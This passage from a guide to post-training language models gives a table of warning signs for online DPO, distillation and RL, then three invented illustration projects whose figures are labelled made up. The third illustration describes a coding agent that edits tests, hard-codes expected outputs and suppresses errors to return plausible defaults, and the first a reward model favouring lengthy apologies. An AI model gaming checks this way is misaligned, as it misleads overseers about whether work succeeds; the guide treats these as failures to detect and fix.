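A team should record these signs from the first step and compare them with the starting model. Each needs a different response depending on the method:

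| Sign | Online DPO | OPD | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length rises or falls sharply | Correct the judge's scores for length; with a verifier, refresh the reference model | Clip extreme token scores; try Semi-OPD if overlap is low | Add a gradual length penalty; lower the learning rate after a sudden jump |
| More answers are cut off | Check whether the limit is deciding the pairs | Mask cut-off answers | Stop counting unfinished answers as wrong |
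| Repetition increases | Read recent pairs and correct the judge | Mask cut-off answers; give a base model a warm-up | Give every token equal weight in the loss |
| KL divergence | If it rises and older skills fade, raise β | If it falls but accuracy doesn't rise, change the teacher | If it rises without a held-out gain, stop or add a penalty |
| Answers become less varied | Use harder prompts once more of them yield no pair | Compare pass@k with the starting student; stop if it falls and variety matters | Drop solved problems; raise the upper clipping limit |
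| Training score rises, held-out score falls | Return to the best held-out checkpoint; collect new labels | Return to that checkpoint; filter with a verifier or change the teacher | Return to that checkpoint; repair the grader before continuing |

KL divergence and the distillation loss don't reliably reveal a collapse, so a run can fail while both look normal. The held-out score and a sample of the model's answers are better evidence of whether the run is healthy.

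Rollout length deserves particular attention in distillation. Zhao, Fu and colleagues tracked length for 16 pairs, and in 15 of them OPD's rollouts late in training were 7 to 113 per cent longer than the initial student's. In one example, the initial student found the hundreds digit of a sum in 5,688 tokens. After 201 steps of OPD, the student worked out the correct digit, but then began to express doubt about it and reached the limit of 16,384 tokens without a final answer.

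### Three invented projects

The following projects are illustrations, and all their details and results are made up.

In Illustration 1, a company is training a support assistant with 3 billion parameters. It has 6,000 comparisons in which users chose the better of two answers, but no teacher model that knows its products. The Playbook's table suggests online DPO. Staff read eight of the model's answers to each of 100 questions and find both helpful and unhelpful ones for 78 of them, so the model can learn from comparing its answers. The team trains a reward model on 5,000 comparisons, and it gives the higher score to the answer users preferred in 72 per cent of the other 1,000. But 13 of the 50 answers it scores highest apologise at length without solving the problem, which users' preferred answers rarely do.

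The team therefore tests offline DPO on the users' own pairs against online DPO with the reward model, at equal cost. Staff who don't know which model wrote which answer compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 400 new questions. They prefer the offline model's answer to the starting model's in 57 per cent of cases, and the online model's in 51 per cent. The standard error is 2.5 points, so only the offline model is clearly better than the starting model. The gap between the two methods isn't conclusive, but the audit results also support offline DPO. The team decides to run offline DPO in rounds, with new user comparisons each time, and will try online DPO again if a later reward model passes the audit.

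In **Illustration 2**, the student is a maths tutor with 1.5 billion parameters. It solves 30 per cent of the target problems, and more than half of the problems are mixed, so RL is possible. An open 32-billion-parameter teacher with the same tokenizer solves 80 per cent. Overlap is 61 per cent, which points to Semi-OPD. The answers that the teacher scores highest are mostly correct and of normal length.

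The team gives each method 150 GPU hours and tests it on 500 new problems, with eight attempts at each. GRPO reaches 36 per cent, OPD 40 and Semi-OPD 45. Semi-OPD's 5-point lead over OPD has a paired standard error of 1.2 points. OPD's answers have also doubled in length. The team chooses Semi-OPD. Maths teachers then read 50 of its correct solutions and find that nine skip steps a pupil would need. The team will try RL next on problems it has held back, but will keep the resulting model only if the explanations don't get worse.

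In the third illustration, a team is post-training a coding agent with 70 billion parameters. The team has 2,000 programming tasks with test suites, and no stronger open model has a matching tokenizer. The agent attempts each of 300 tasks eight times. It gets mixed results on 45 per cent of them, always fails on 40 per cent and always succeeds on 15 per cent. This favors RL. Online DPO could use the same passing and failing attempts, but the pilot budget covers only one method at this size.

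Engineers read 50 passing solutions and find seven that edit the tests or hard-code the expected outputs. They move the tests out of the agent's reach and add hidden ones. A second audit of 60 solutions finds no cheating, so the true rate of cheating is probably below 5 per cent.

During the pilot, the pass rate on training tests rises from 33 to 52 per cent. On 400 separate tasks with hidden tests, it rises from 31 to 39 per cent by step 120, then falls to 32 by step 200. The paired standard error is 2 points, so the fall is unlikely to be chance. The latest solutions suppress every error and return a plausible default value. The engineers add tests for this and resume from step 120, and this time both scores rise. The team approves a full RL run, keeps the hidden tests out of the reward and repeats the audit at every saved checkpoint.
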